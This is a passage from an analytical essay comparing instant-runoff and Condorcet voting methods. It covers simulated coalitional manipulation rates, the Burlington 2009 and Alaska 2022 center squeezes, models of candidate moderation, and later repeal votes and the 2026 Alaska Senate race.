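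The order of the methods in the model matched Durand's real data well, although the model's only input is the number of candidates. The absolute rates were much lower for the FairVote elections than for the Netflix films. But in profiles with at least five candidates, the rates for Ranked Pairs, Beat Path and minimax were within half a percentage point of one another in both datasets. IRV's rate stayed below 12% for every number of candidates in the Netflix data.

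Green-Armytage provides a direct comparison that includes the hybrids. He simulated 10,000 elections with 99 voters for each combination of settings. These are the percentages that a coalition could manipulate with five candidates:

| Method | One issue | Two issues | Four issues | Impartial culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woodall, Benham | 48.7 | 18.6 | 4.8 | 25.5 |
| Smith-IRV, Tideman's alternative | 51.2 | 19.4 | 4.9 | 25.5 |
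| IRV | 48.7 | 20.9 | 6.8 | 32.7 |
| Minimax | 55.0 | 49.0 | 41.3 | 99.5 |
| Ranked Pairs | 56.0 | 49.2 | 41.3 | 99.5 |
| Beat Path | 56.0 | 49.2 | 41.3 | 99.5 |
| Plurality | 73.2 | 69.3 | 59.9 | 100.0 |

These are minimum figures, because Green-Armytage required everyone in a coalition to cast the same ballot. He thinks this makes little difference for most methods, but it may understate how often coalitions can manipulate IRV. The coalitions in de Panafieu and colleagues' proof have to divide their first places among several candidates. The proof's limit for five candidates is 49.9%, well above the 32.7% here, though the small electorate may account for some of that gap. Even 49.9% is far below the 99.5% for Ranked Pairs.

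The number of issues matters more. With three candidates on a single left-right line, coalitions could manipulate IRV and the hybrids in 14.0% of elections and Ranked Pairs in 15.2%. With two issues, they could manipulate IRV in 4.5%, the hybrids in 3.8% and Ranked Pairs in 18.9%. *New Simulation Results on Coalitional Manipulation* (2014), which compared 22 voting systems, also found that the advantage of IRV and its variants seems to disappear when preferences fit on a line.

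The center squeeze is probably the main reason. When one occurs, a coalition can manipulate IRV, because the majority who prefer the middle candidate to the winner can compromise. Coalitions can often manipulate the hybrids in these elections too, by burying.

Perturbed culture almost never produces such a squeeze in a large electorate, because the strongest candidate has the most first places in every group of candidates. IRV's threshold of zero therefore partly reflects the choice of model. The weight this threshold deserves depends on how closely real voters' preferences fit a single line.

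Among the hybrids, coalitions can manipulate Smith-IRV and Tideman's alternative method, which satisfy ISDA, slightly more often than Woodall's and Benham's methods, which fail it. The largest gap is with six candidates and one issue, where the rates are 66.0% and 62.2%.

*Statistical evaluation of voting rules* (Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman, 2016) compared 54 rules on elections from six sources, including two surveys. Apart from dictatorships, IRV and the Condorcet-IRV hybrids were the most resistant to manipulation. That resistance does not seem to leave voters with much worse winners. Most rules scored about the same on voters' total satisfaction with the winner, with plurality among the few poor performers.

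### What adding the Condorcet criterion does

The Condorcet criterion does not in itself make a method easier to manipulate, though the figures for Ranked Pairs might suggest that it does. *Can a Condorcet Rule Have a Low Coalitional Manipulability?* (Durand, Mathieu and Noirie, 2016) discusses a theorem about changing any method so that it elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one, and otherwise works as before. A coalition can manipulate the new method only in elections where a coalition could already manipulate the old one, so the manipulation rate cannot rise, whichever model produces the elections.

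The theorem has one condition: under the old method, any majority of voters who know everybody else's ballots must be able to elect any candidate they choose. Plurality, the two-round system, IRV, Borda and all Condorcet methods meet it. Leaving aside exact ties, the proof has three cases:

1. **There is no Condorcet winner.** Both methods elect the same candidate, and some majority prefers somebody else. By the condition, that majority can get its way under the old method, which is therefore manipulable anyway.
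2. **There is a Condorcet winner, but the old method elects somebody else.** A majority prefers the Condorcet winner to that candidate, so the old method is again manipulable.
3. **Both methods elect the Condorcet winner, X.** Suppose a coalition can elect Y under the new method. The majority who prefer X to Y are not in the coalition, so Y still loses to X and cannot be the Condorcet winner on the altered ballots. The new method must therefore have elected Y by falling back on the old one. The same ballots would elect Y under the old method.

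For most familiar methods, the change also makes some unsafe elections safe. Suppose there are nine voters. One ranks A first, and each of B1, B2, B3 and B4 has two supporters, all of whom rank A second. IRV eliminates A first. The seven voters who prefer A to the eventual winner could have elected A by ranking A first.

No coalition can stop A from winning under any Condorcet method. For any two of A's rivals, at least five of the nine voters prefer A to both. If a coalition tries to help one rival by ranking another above A, those voters still give A a majority over both. Durand and colleagues call such a candidate a *resistant Condorcet winner*. About 41% of the FairVote profiles have one, compared with 7% of the Netflix profiles.

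IRV's good results are consistent with the theorem, which compares each method with its own Condorcet version. For IRV, that version is Darlington's rule, not Ranked Pairs, and it can never be more manipulable than IRV.

The theorem does not apply in the same way to Smith-IRV or Tideman's alternative method, because they can elect a different candidate from IRV even when there is no Condorcet winner. In Green-Armytage's one-issue elections with five candidates, both methods were slightly more manipulable than IRV.

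A majority does not always need the information that the theorem assumes it has. Under IRV or any Condorcet method, a majority can elect any candidate by ranking that candidate first, whatever the other voters do. *Obvious group manipulations in voting* (2026) proves that every method with this property is sometimes open to what it calls obvious group manipulation.

### Candidates who enter or withdraw

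Green-Armytage also measured how often a losing candidate could get a result they preferred by withdrawing, and how often an outsider could do so by entering the race. He assumed that candidates prefer winners whose positions are close to their own. With four issues and five candidates, a losing candidate had a reason to withdraw in 25.1% of elections under plurality, 6.0% under IRV, 0.7% under the hybrids, and at most 0.4% under Ranked Pairs, Beat Path and minimax. With 15 candidates, the rate rose to 29.8% under IRV and 2.5% under the hybrids, but only to 1.4% under Ranked Pairs.

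Left has such a reason to withdraw in the 100-voter election under IRV. Under a Condorcet method, no candidate has one unless there is a cycle, and cycles are rare in these simulations.

Candidates had a reason to enter much less often. With two candidates in the race and five more who could join, the rate was at most 0.2% under IRV and every Condorcet method, compared with 5.9% under Borda.

These simulations assume that everyone votes sincerely, so they do not cover a camp that recruits a decoy candidate and then uses it to bury a rival. That strategy is probably the more serious threat to Ranked Pairs.

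### What the rate leaves out

An election counts as manipulable even if the manipulation would be very hard to carry out. The coalition can be half the electorate, and it is assumed to know every other ballot and to face no response from its opponents. A plan that needs 46 of A's 49 supporters counts as much as one that needs nine of Left's 36. B's supporters could retaliate and elect C, but that makes no difference either.

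A coalition's chance of changing the result depends heavily on its size. De Panafieu and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Lirong Xia, which shows that if the number of manipulators stays fixed while the electorate grows, their chance of changing the result falls roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of voters. Four times as many voters would roughly halve it.

Computing the right ballots may also be difficult. Deciding whether IRV is manipulable is NP-complete, so no known algorithm does it efficiently as the number of candidates grows. The best exact method takes time proportional to the number of voters multiplied by the number of possible rankings. But five candidates have only 120 possible rankings, so the computation would be easy with all the ballots, and a campaign's bigger problem is not having them.

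The rate also counts all changes of winner equally. When Left's supporters compromise under IRV, they replace Right with Center, whom 56 of the 100 voters prefer. When A's supporters bury B under Ranked Pairs, they replace a Condorcet winner with a candidate whom a majority likes less. Each election counts against its method, although many people would regard the first change as an improvement.

For these reasons, de Panafieu and colleagues recommend reading the rate as a measure of regret after the vote, especially in large elections. Voters who see the full results may realize they could have elected somebody they preferred. Durand and colleagues give the example of the 2002 French presidential election, where left-wing voters learned only afterwards that uniting behind the main left-wing candidate would probably have kept the main right-wing candidate from winning. Such regret can make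 people doubt the result and the voting method, even if nobody could have organized the coalition in advance.

Regret is a convincing interpretation when voters failed to compromise, as in France. It seems less natural for burying, because A's supporters would have to regret that 46 of them had not ranked B below a candidate they liked even less.

In their 2024 comparison of plurality and IRV, Andrew Eggers and Tobias Nowacki instead considered what a voter can expect to gain from a strategic ballot before she knows the result. This depends on how likely her ballot is to change the winner and how much she would prefer the new one. She may have almost no reason to vote strategically even in an election that a perfectly informed coalition could overturn. Their comparison does not include the Condorcet methods.

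### One voter with limited information

Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2025), in *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, measured how much a single voter gained on average by submitting a strategic ballot instead of a sincere one under eight methods, including several Condorcet methods. They trained more than 100,000 neural networks, programs that learn from examples, to vote strategically in committees of five to 21 members with three to six candidates. Each network received one voter's preferences and some limited information about the other voters' preferences, such as the number of first places or who beats whom, and then chose a ranking to submit.

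The study used networks of 26 sizes because a method that only large networks can exploit is presumably harder to manipulate. It also calculated how much an ideal manipulator who knew every ballot would gain.

The networks could easily exploit Borda. They gained little under IRV, although an ideal manipulator could gain a good deal. Split Cycle, which satisfies the Smith criterion, and minimax were the most resistant methods overall. When voters and candidates had positions on two issues, even the best networks could not gain on average under either method.

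The networks' gains depended heavily on the kind of information they received. Under IRV, a network given only the candidate who would win if everyone voted sincerely could achieve 30 to 40% of the ideal manipulator's gain. Under minimax and Split Cycle, the same information was almost useless, and acting on it sometimes made the voter worse off. In the two models without issue positions, large networks given only who beats whom could gain something under all eight methods. The exact margins were much more useful than this only under Borda and Black's method.

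Split Cycle's success here is consistent with its weaker record against coalitions. A single voter can change the result only when it is extremely close, which almost never happens in a large election, while a coalition can overcome a substantial margin. The networks' results are therefore better evidence about committees than about public elections. The paper leaves coalitions of networks to future work.

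Stable Voting, which also satisfies the Smith criterion, was barely manipulable with 11 voters but more manipulable with 10. An even number of voters allows exact head-to-head ties, and Stable Voting resolves more of these into a single winner than minimax does, which gives one voter more influence. Ranked Pairs and Beat Path were not tested. Both always choose from among Split Cycle's winners, but so does Stable Voting, so they may not be as resistant to manipulation as Split Cycle.

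## Center squeezes in real ballots and in models of the electorate

A method that meets the Smith criterion cannot squeeze out a centrist who beats every rival head to head. That candidate is the entire Smith set, so the method must elect them even if they have the fewest first-choice votes. The guarantee holds only if the ballots show those wins. Voters have to rank sincerely, and enough of them have to rank the centrist above the rival they like least. A ballot that lists only a favorite doesn't show how the voter compares the other candidates.

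### Burlington, 2009

Five candidates ran for mayor of Burlington, Vermont, in March 2009, and IRV eliminated two of them, James Simpson and Dan Smith, early on. That left Bob Kiss, the Progressive incumbent, Andy Montroll, a Democrat, and Kurt Wright, a Republican. McCune and McCune (2021), in *The Curious Case of the 2021 Minneapolis Ward 2 City Council Election*, give the ballots at that stage:

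| First choice | Kiss second | Montroll second | Wright second | Nobody else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kiss | – | 2,043 | 371 | 568 | 2,982 |
| Montroll | 1,332 | – | 767 | 455 | 2,554 |
| Wright | 495 | 1,513 | – | 1,289 | 3,297 |

Montroll had the fewest first-place votes, so IRV eliminated him. Of his ballots, 1,332 went to Kiss and 767 to Wright, while 455 ranked neither and dropped out of the count. Kiss beat Wright 4,314 to 4,064.

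Montroll had 2,554 supporters of his own, and 1,513 Wright supporters ranked him second. Kiss had 2,982 supporters, and 495 Wright supporters ranked him second. Montroll therefore beats Kiss 4,067 to 3,477. Counted the same way, he beats Wright 4,597 to 3,668. Kiss beat Wright in the final round of the IRV count. Montroll also beat the two candidates who had already been eliminated, as *Stable Voting* (2021) notes, so he was the Condorcet winner. Every method that meets the Smith criterion would have elected him on these ballots.

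Montroll was the Condorcet winner and therefore the only candidate immune to majority complaints. IRV would have elected him if Wright had not run. Wright had the most first-place votes but lost head-to-head to both Montroll and Kiss, so his candidacy would not have changed the result under a method that satisfies ISDA.

The result depended on who came third. If 372 of the 1,513 voters who ranked Wright first, Montroll second and Kiss third had compromised by putting Montroll first, Wright would have been one vote behind Montroll and been eliminated instead. Extra support for Kiss could also have eliminated Wright. McCune and McCune suppose that 300 voters who ranked Wright first, Kiss second and Montroll third, and 450 who ranked only Wright, had voted for Kiss alone. Wright would then have had 2,547 first-place votes, seven fewer than Montroll, and Montroll would have beaten Kiss 4,067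 to 3,927.

### Alaska, August 2022

Alaska first used IRV in a special election to replace Don Young, the state's only member of the US House, who had died in office. Mary Peltola was a Democrat, and Sarah Palin and Nick Begich were Republicans, with Begich the less polarizing of the two. Graham-Squire and McCune (2022), in *A Mathematical Analysis of the 2022 Alaska Special Election for US House*, reconstructed the ballots, leaving out write-in candidates:

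| First choice | Begich second | Palin second | Peltola second | Nobody else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Begich | – | 27,053 | 15,467 | 11,290 | 53,810 |
| Palin | 34,049 | – | 3,652 | 21,272 | 58,973 |
| Peltola | 47,407 | 4,645 | – | 23,747 | 75,799 |

IRV eliminated Begich and transferred 27,053 of his ballots to Palin and 15,467 to Peltola, who won 91,266 to 86,026. Head to head, the totals were:

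- Begich beat Peltola 87,859 to 79,451
- Begich beat Palin 101,217 to 63,618
- Peltola beat Palin 91,266 to 86,026

Begich was therefore the Condorcet winner, and a Smith-consistent method would have elected him. Palin lost to both other candidates, but her presence changed the IRV winner from Begich to Peltola.

Palin's supporters had the most reason to regret their votes. If 2,582 of the 34,049 who ranked Palin first, Begich second and Peltola third had put Begich first, he would have won. He would also have won if 5,164 of them had stayed home, because IRV would have eliminated Palin first and Begich would still have beaten Peltola. Graham-Squire and McCune call this the first documented no-show paradox in an American ranked-choice election.

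Neither centrist was ranked above the IRV winner by a majority of all voters. The 87,859 ballots that favored Begich are 46.6% of the ballots in the table, and the 4,067 that favored Montroll are 46.0% of those in Burlington's final three. Both still won these comparisons because many voters, such as the 21,272 who ranked only Palin, expressed no preference between the centrist and the IRV winner.

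### How often IRV misses a Condorcet winner

*BallotRank* (Todd and Volić, 2026) analyzed 510 American elections for public office between 2004 and 2024 and 28 officer elections at the American Psychological Association. All but two of the 538 had a Condorcet winner. The only elections it describes in which IRV failed to elect that winner are Burlington and Alaska. If there were no others, IRV's failure rate was 0.4%. *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data* (2025) also found two elections without a Condorcet winner, out of 421.

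The 0.4% includes many elections in which a candidate won a majority of first places, which makes a squeeze impossible. *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (Graham-Squire and McCune, 2023) excludes those and covers 182 elections that went to at least a second round. IRV failed to elect the Condorcet winner in two of the 181 that had one, or 1.1%. With only two such cases, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1% to 4% if these elections were a random sample.

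McCune and McCune found a cycle in the 2021 election for Minneapolis's Ward 2 council seat, in which Yusra Arab beat Cam Gordon 4,324 to 4,098, Gordon beat Robin Worlobah 3,708 to 3,635, and Worlobah beat Arab 4,056 to 4,037. IRV elected Worlobah. Which candidate is immune to majority complaints depends on how one measures majorities. By margins, Worlobah's 19-vote win over Arab is the weakest of the three, so Arab is the only immune candidate. By winning votes, Gordon's win over Worlobah is the weakest, so Worlobah is the only immune candidate. Todd and Volić list Worlobah as the winner under minimax, Ranked Pairs and Beat Path, which is consistent with measuring by winning votes.

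The other cycle came in a 2022 school board election in Oakland, California. Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46. The same three Condorcet methods and IRV all elect Hutchinson. Officials first declared Resnick the winner because of an error in their IRV count.

Cycles are somewhat more common elsewhere in Todd and Volić's data. Of 1,070 Scottish council elections, most for several seats, 14 had no Condorcet winner. All 328 Australian elections had a Condorcet winner, but 26% of 22,309 polls from an online voting service did not. The polls that did have one averaged nine options and only 33 voters, so exact ties probably account for many of the failures, and the polls are weak evidence about public elections.

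Voters can also cause a squeeze on purpose. Graham-Squire and McCune found seven elections among their 182 in which some voters could have changed the winner by ranking a different candidate first. In four of these, IRV had elected the Condorcet winner. One of the four was the 2008 race for executive of Pierce County, Washington, where McCarthy beat Bunney 136,346 to 132,292 after IRV had eliminated Goings. If 15,000 of the 27,661 voters who ranked Bunney, Goings, McCarthy had put Goings first, McCarthy would have dropped to third and Goings would have won.

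With more than about 26,500 such voters, IRV would have eliminated Bunney instead, and McCarthy would still have won. Graham-Squire and McCune reasonably doubt that anybody could aim for so narrow a range. Under a Condorcet method, the maneuver would not change the winner, because moving Goings from second to first on those ballots leaves both of McCarthy's majorities unchanged.

The Institute for Mathematics and Democracy's *Empirical Analysis of Ranked Choice Voting Methods* concludes from about 4,000 real ranked elections, roughly half of them political, that the choice between IRV and a Condorcet method will make little practical difference. This is a fair description of past elections but a less reliable forecast of elections under a Condorcet method.

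### What ballots cast under IRV cannot show

None of the American public elections in these counts used a Condorcet method, so their ballots don't show how often voters would bury rivals under one. Compromising is the more likely distortion under IRV. A voter who expects a squeeze may rank the centrist first, which would make the recorded rate of squeezes too low. The Democracy Reform Primer Series reports no sign of widespread strategic voting in these elections but adds that nobody has examined the matter closely. Alaska's November 2022 election is a small test, because the same three candidates ran again, with a fourth who took less than 2% of the vote. Palin's supporters had seen the August results, but she still finished about 5,000 first-place votes ahead of Begich. Voters with unusually good information do not seem to have changed their behavior much. However, compromising would no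 longer have helped Palin's supporters, because Peltola had gained enough support to be the Condorcet winner.

Incomplete rankings are a larger problem. Some voters choose not to rank every candidate, and some cities limit how many they can rank. Minneapolis allows three rankings however many candidates run. In 72 of Graham-Squire and McCune's 182 elections, the ballot did not let voters rank everyone. In 95, the IRV winner had less than half of all the ballots in the final round. The lowest share was 24.3%, in a 2010 race for San Francisco's Board of Supervisors.

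A count of Condorcet winners who lost can include only those whom the ballots identify. If a centrist would beat every other candidate one-on-one but too few voters ranked enough candidates to show it, researchers record a different Condorcet winner, or none, and miss the squeeze.

The ballots also leave out people who chose not to run. The Democracy Reform Primer Series illustrates this with the 2022 Senate race in Ohio. Rob Portman, the retiring Republican senator, would probably have lost a primary to JD Vance, but he could have run as an independent against Vance and the Democrat, Tim Ryan. Foley and Maskin guess that 46% of voters would have ranked Vance first, 38% Ryan and 16% Portman. IRV would have eliminated Portman and elected Vance over Ryan, 55 to 45. Head to head, Portman would have beaten Vance 54 to 46 and Ryan 60 to 40. Candidates in that position have little reason to run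 under plurality or IRV, so their defeats don't show up in the ballots.

### A model with complete rankings

Simulations can add the missing candidates. *Beyond the Spoiler Effect* (Atkinson, Foley and Ganz, 2024) models the electorate of each American state using the Cooperative Election Study, a survey of more than 50,000 people. It places voters on a line from −0.5 to 0.5 according to how strongly they identify with a party. Strong Democrats get random positions in the leftmost fifth, people with no party in the middle fifth, and strong Republicans in the rightmost fifth. In many states this produces a *bimodal* electorate, with two large clusters and few people between them.

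For each simulated election, the model picks four voters at random to be the candidates, the same number as on Alaska's general election ballot. Every voter then ranks all four from nearest to farthest. The published study ran 100,000 elections per state. In every state, the Condorcet winners were closer to the median voter, on average, than the IRV winners. Foley wrote on the Election Law Blog that the gap was much wider in the bimodal states.

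The direction of this result follows from the assumptions. When voters rank everybody by distance along a line, by Black's theorem the Condorcet winner is the candidate nearest the median voter, so no method could do better on this measure than one that elects the Condorcet winner. The simulations add an estimate of how far IRV falls short. AIhub's *The Moderating Effect of Instant Runoff Voting* (2024) reports a mathematical proof by Tomlinson, Ugander and Kleinberg that IRV does have a moderating effect compared with plurality.

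### What happens when voters stop early

McCune, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Candidate Moderation Under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting*, kept the line and the randomly drawn candidates but changed how voters behave. They placed respondents on the line by how liberal or conservative each claimed to be, which usually produced three clusters. They also made a bimodal version by moving people who had chosen "middle of the road" towards the party they favored. They ran 100,000 elections, each with 100,001 voters, for each combination of settings in every state and the District of Columbia.

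The team compared six models of behavior. The details here are for four candidates:

- **Theoretical ideal.** Everyone votes, knows where the candidates stand and ranks them all.
- **Ideological truncation.** Voters leave off any candidate more than 0.26 away, about a quarter of the line.
- **Random truncation.** Each voter has a 34% chance of ranking one candidate and a 20% chance of ranking two, wherever the candidates stand.
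- **Abstention.** People stay home unless some candidate is within 0.14 of them.
- **Noise.** Each voter misjudges each candidate's position by up to 0.14 in either direction.
- **Most realistic.** This combines ideological truncation, abstention and noise.

The team chose the truncation settings to match real ranked-choice elections without a strong majority candidate, in which about a third of voters typically rank only one candidate. The table gives the average distance between the winner and the median voter across all states, for four candidates and bimodal electorates:

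| Model | Condorcet | IRV | IRV winner farther away by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical ideal | 0.101 | 0.142 | 40.6% |
| Ideological truncation | 0.144 | 0.148 | 2.8% |
| Random truncation | 0.129 | 0.152 | 17.8% |
| Abstention | 0.140 | 0.182 | 30.0% |
| Noise | 0.101 | 0.141 | 39.6% |
| Most realistic | 0.173 | 0.183 | 5.8% |

Ideological truncation alone removes almost all of the difference, because it moves the Condorcet winners away from the median and hardly moves the IRV winners.

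In the 100-voter election between Left, Center and Right, Center beats Right 56 to 44 because all 36 of Left's supporters rank Center second. If 13 of them list only Left, Right beats Center 44 to 43. Right also beats Left, so Right becomes the Condorcet winner, and a Condorcet method elects the same candidate as IRV. If every voter lists only a favorite, every head-to-head comparison compares first-place votes, so plurality, IRV and all Condorcet methods elect the same candidate.

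Truncation especially hurts centrists because they depend heavily on second choices from both wings. In Alaska, Begich would have lost to Peltola if another 8,409 of Palin's supporters had left him off their ballots. Palin urged her supporters to rank only her, and 36% ranked nobody else. Portman's imagined victory in Ohio is just as fragile, since it assumes that all of Ryan's supporters would rank Portman above Vance. If about a quarter of them had ranked only Ryan, Vance would have been the Condorcet winner. By comparison, 31% of Peltola's supporters in Alaska ranked only her.

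Whether this counts as a failure depends on why voters stop ranking, which the ballots don't show. A voter who ranks only Left because Center and Right seem equally bad has reported her preferences accurately. But if she prefers Center to Right and leaves both unranked, her ballot can help hide a majority for Center over Right.

### How far the reply goes

Whether the gap nearly disappears depends on why voters shorten their ballots. The ideological rule assumes that voters on the wings leave off a distant centrist even when the only other serious candidate is much worse. McCune and colleagues concede that such a voter might well rank everyone to make sure the worst candidate comes last. When the model shortens ballots at random instead, IRV winners are still 17.8% farther from the median. Nobody has established which rule better matches how voters behave.

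The number of candidates matters too. With three candidates and bimodal electorates, IRV winners were about 16% farther from the median in the ideal model and about 10% farther under either kind of truncation or in the most realistic model, so more than half of the ideal model's gap remained. Both documented American squeezes were contests among three serious candidates.

The results also differ by state. With four candidates and bimodal electorates, the most realistic model reduces the gap from 41% to 8% in Michigan and from 36% to 23% in Alaska, and it eliminates Vermont's 14% gap.

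Two methods can also elect winners at similar average distances from the median but disagree about individual elections. In one version of the Michigan model, with three clusters of voters and the most realistic behavior, IRV winners were on average slightly closer to the median than Condorcet winners, but the two methods chose different candidates in about 35% of the elections. IRV elected more candidates who were somewhat liberal or in the middle, and Condorcet voting elected more who were somewhat conservative.

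That 35% is far above the rate in real ballots, where the two methods almost always agree. Candidates drawn at random from the electorate probably differ a lot from the people who run for office. Parties and primaries narrow the field, weak candidates attract few votes, and some centrists don't run. The simulations are therefore better at showing how sensitive each method is to voters' behavior than at predicting how often a squeeze will occur.

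Once the simulated voters stopped ranking every candidate, Condorcet methods did not elect the most moderate winners. With four candidates, bimodal electorates and the most realistic voter behavior, the winner's average distance from the median was smaller under Borda (0.166) and Bucklin (0.163). Bucklin voting adds second choices to first choices, then third choices, until a candidate has been counted on a majority of ballots. But the simulated voters do not vote strategically, and Borda is very easy to manipulate.

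A Condorcet method could also change how many candidates people rank. McCune and colleagues see no strong reason to expect fuller ballots, since many voters already leave candidates unranked under IRV. Because Condorcet methods fail later-no-harm, campaigns would have more reason to ask supporters to rank only one candidate. To avoid this problem, Foley and Maskin propose a different ballot. An open primary would select three candidates, and in the general election voters would choose between each pair: Ryan or Portman, Ryan or Vance, Portman or Vance. Voters could still skip a question, but they would have to do so knowingly.

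### Where candidates stand and who runs

The analysis so far holds the candidates' positions fixed, but supporters of Condorcet voting argue that its main benefit would come from changing them. If a candidate near the median can beat anyone farther away, centrists have a reason to run and everyone else has a reason to move toward the median. Atkinson and Ganz argue in *Robust Electoral Competition* that this pressure would make winners more representative than they are under plurality or IRV.

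IRV can push a moderate in the opposite direction. In *Ranked Choice Voting and Political Polarization* (2023), Atkinson and Ganz modeled an election with one candidate at the median and one on each side. The median candidate wins if she reaches the final round, so she needs enough first-place votes to get there.

If voters are spread evenly from −1 to 1 and the candidates stand at −0.8, 0 and 0.8, the moderate at 0 gets everyone between −0.4 and 0.4. That is 40% of the vote, and each rival gets 30%, so she survives the first round of IRV and wins. If half of the voters between −0.5 and 0.5 then move outward and spread evenly over the outer parts of the line, she has only 20%, her rivals have 40% each, and IRV eliminates her. To survive, she has to move past 0.48, more than halfway towards the candidate on the right. At 0.5 she takes 27.5% to his 26.25%, so IRV eliminates him and she then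 beats the candidate on the left. Under a Condorcet method she could have stayed at 0 and won, as long as voters ranked everyone.

Polarization can help or hurt the moderate in this model, depending on which voters become more extreme. If only the voters who were already extreme do, the candidates drawn from among them are more extreme as well, so more voters rank the moderate first. She does worse when the center loses voters, and Atkinson and Ganz argue from survey data that this has been happening in the United States.

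The evidence that candidates would respond as the argument predicts is thin. It consists mostly of models, plus examples such as Portman's decision not to run, which could have had other reasons. Atkinson and Ganz point to Australia, which has long used IRV with little sign of more moderate results than in other democracies. But that evidence is about IRV and doesn't show what a Condorcet method would have done there. *When Does Ranked-Choice Voting Reduce Polarization?*, which simulates candidates who shift position to gain votes under IRV and plurality, describes little consensus even about how those two methods compare.

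Candidates would also have alternatives to moving toward the center. McCune and colleagues imagine Alaska's 2022 election under a Condorcet method, with polls showing Begich ahead of both rivals. Peltola and Palin could each adopt positions closer to his. They could also keep their positions and ask their supporters to bury him or to rank nobody else. If the candidates did all crowd around the median, voters might see little difference between them and rank only their favorite, while a third or fourth candidate might see no reason to run.

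## Whether voters accept the winner

A losing candidate's supporters may find no fault in the argument for the winner and still refuse to accept the result. The three criteria concern only the argument. If a method satisfies all three, the ballots provide a counterargument to every majority that ranked another candidate above the winner. Acceptance depends on whether the loser concedes, whether anybody sues, and whether voters keep the method when they have a chance to repeal it.

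Opponents of a winner chosen by ranked ballots usually make one or more of these complaints:

- The winner trailed in first-place votes.
- A majority preferred somebody else.
- Many ballots were *exhausted*, meaning that they ranked none of the remaining candidates and dropped out of the count.
- Ordinary voters cannot follow or check the count.
- Somebody planted a candidate to take votes from a rival.

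Immunity to majority complaints covers only the complaint that a majority preferred another candidate. Burlington and Alaska are the best-known American cases in which IRV did not elect the Condorcet winner, and both places later held votes on whether to keep IRV.

### Burlington repealed IRV and then brought it back

Burlington's voters repealed IRV by 52% to 48% in March 2010, a year after it elected Bob Kiss. Eppley attributed the repeal to Andy Montroll's defeat under IRV, since he would have won under a Smith-consistent method.

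The rule that replaced IRV fits this explanation badly, because voters who were angry that Montroll lost gained nothing from it. The city returned to its older system, in which a candidate with at least 40% of the vote wins and otherwise the top two meet in a runoff. Kurt Wright had only 37% even after IRV had eliminated the two weakest candidates. With the same preferences, Montroll would have finished third again, and Wright and Kiss would have gone to a runoff, which Kiss would have won unless turnout changed.

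Kiss had also become unpopular for reasons unrelated to the count. In late 2009, his administration came under attack over the money it had put into Burlington Telecom, the city's own telephone and internet company. Voting to repeal IRV was one way to protest against him.

Wright's supporters had a different grievance, since their candidate had received the most first-choice votes. Electing Montroll would not have resolved it, because he had even fewer first-choice votes than Kiss. They might still have minded Montroll less, because about three times as many of them ranked him second as ranked Kiss second.

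Burlington voters later approved a return to ranked ballots, in 2021 for city council elections and in 2023 for mayoral elections, both times with IRV as the counting method. Because the city readopted the rule under which Montroll had lost, its earlier repeal of that rule is weak evidence that voters reject a method for failing to elect a Condorcet winner.

### Alaska kept IRV after a center squeeze

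Alaska's voters narrowly adopted their system in 2020. All candidates compete in one open primary, in which each voter picks a single candidate, and the top four advance to a general election under IRV. The system was first used statewide in the special election of August 2022, when IRV eliminated Nick Begich even though he would have beaten each rival head to head. If such a result were enough to turn voters against a method, the two repeal votes that followed should have shown it.

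Election officials initially reported that repeal had failed by 664 votes in the 2024 election. A review before certification raised the margin to 737, according to IVN, a news site that favors the reform. The Alaska Republican Party then asked for a recount. *Lieutenant Governor Nancy Dahlstrom Announces Completion of Ballot Measure 2 Recount* (2024), from the Office of the Lieutenant Governor of Alaska, gives the result as 160,973 votes against repeal and 160,230 in favor, a margin of 743.

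The second repeal attempt, in November 2026, failed by 54% to 46%, according to *Results in Alaska’s 2026 ranked choice voting elections* (Huang, 2026), written for FairVote, which campaigns for ranked-choice voting. More people voted against repeal than for any statewide candidate that year, so the opposition to repeal must have extended beyond one party's base.

Percival (2026), in *Alaska voters reject ranked-choice repeal after chaotic election*, writes that critics called the system confusing and complained that it let little-known candidates advance with very little support. They also took the withdrawal of stronger candidates after the primary as a sign of tactical maneuvering. Defenders answered that open primaries give voters more say over who reaches the general election, and that rankings let people support a minor candidate and still choose between the leading ones.

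*Alaska voters reject ballot measure seeking to repeal open primaries* (2026), an Associated Press story in the Daily Sitka Sentinel, reports that supporters credited the system with pushing candidates to build broader coalitions and making the legislature more moderate. Donald Trump was among the opponents who called it confusing, and Elon Musk gave money to the repeal effort. In 2024, the repeal side complained about the millions of dollars its opponents had spent.

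Neither news story lists Begich's defeat in 2022 among the reasons for repeal. Short news reports leave a lot out, so some voters may well have had it in mind. But if the repeal campaign had thought the defeat was its best argument, it would presumably have emphasized it enough for reporters to mention it.

The votes also bundled several questions together. The 2026 measure would have ended ranked ballots, brought back party primaries and repealed a rule requiring campaigns to disclose the sources of donations above $2,000. A voter who disliked IRV could have opposed the measure to keep the open primary or the disclosure rule, and one who liked IRV could have supported it because they disliked the open primary.

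Begich, who lost in the 2022 squeeze, has since done well under the same system. He held Alaska's House seat in 2026, and during that campaign he urged Republicans to rank every Republican on the ballot. By then, his supporters had less to gain from repeal than in late 2022.

### The two Dan Sullivans

Alaska's 2026 Senate race led to a much sharper dispute over strategic nomination. Senator Dan S. Sullivan, the Republican incumbent, faced the Democrat Mary Peltola. Daniel J. Sullivan Jr., a retired teacher unrelated to the senator, was also on the ballot. Election officials had tried to exclude him from the primary, but a state judge overturned their decision and the Alaska Supreme Court upheld the ruling.

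In late October, *The New York Times* reported that people tied to Peltola's campaign had helped recruit the teacher. Hanson notes in *Dan Sullivan Concedes Alaska Senate Race While Citing Election Probes* (2026) that the report relied partly on a former campaign manager who had lost her job before the primary and later tried to retract her statements. Peltola, the national Democratic Senate committee and the teacher all denied the allegations. The Alaska Beacon wrote in *Alaska Division of Elections certifies 2026 election results* (2026) that it had not independently verified them. Federal and state authorities opened criminal investigations, which were still going on in late November. Nobody had been charged by then.

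The Justice Department sued in federal court to block certification if the senator lost by fewer votes than his namesake received. The judge dismissed the suit two days before the election.

The certified count made the question moot:

| Candidate | First-place votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mary Peltola | 144,583 | 50.1% |
| Dan S. Sullivan | 132,022 | 45.8% |
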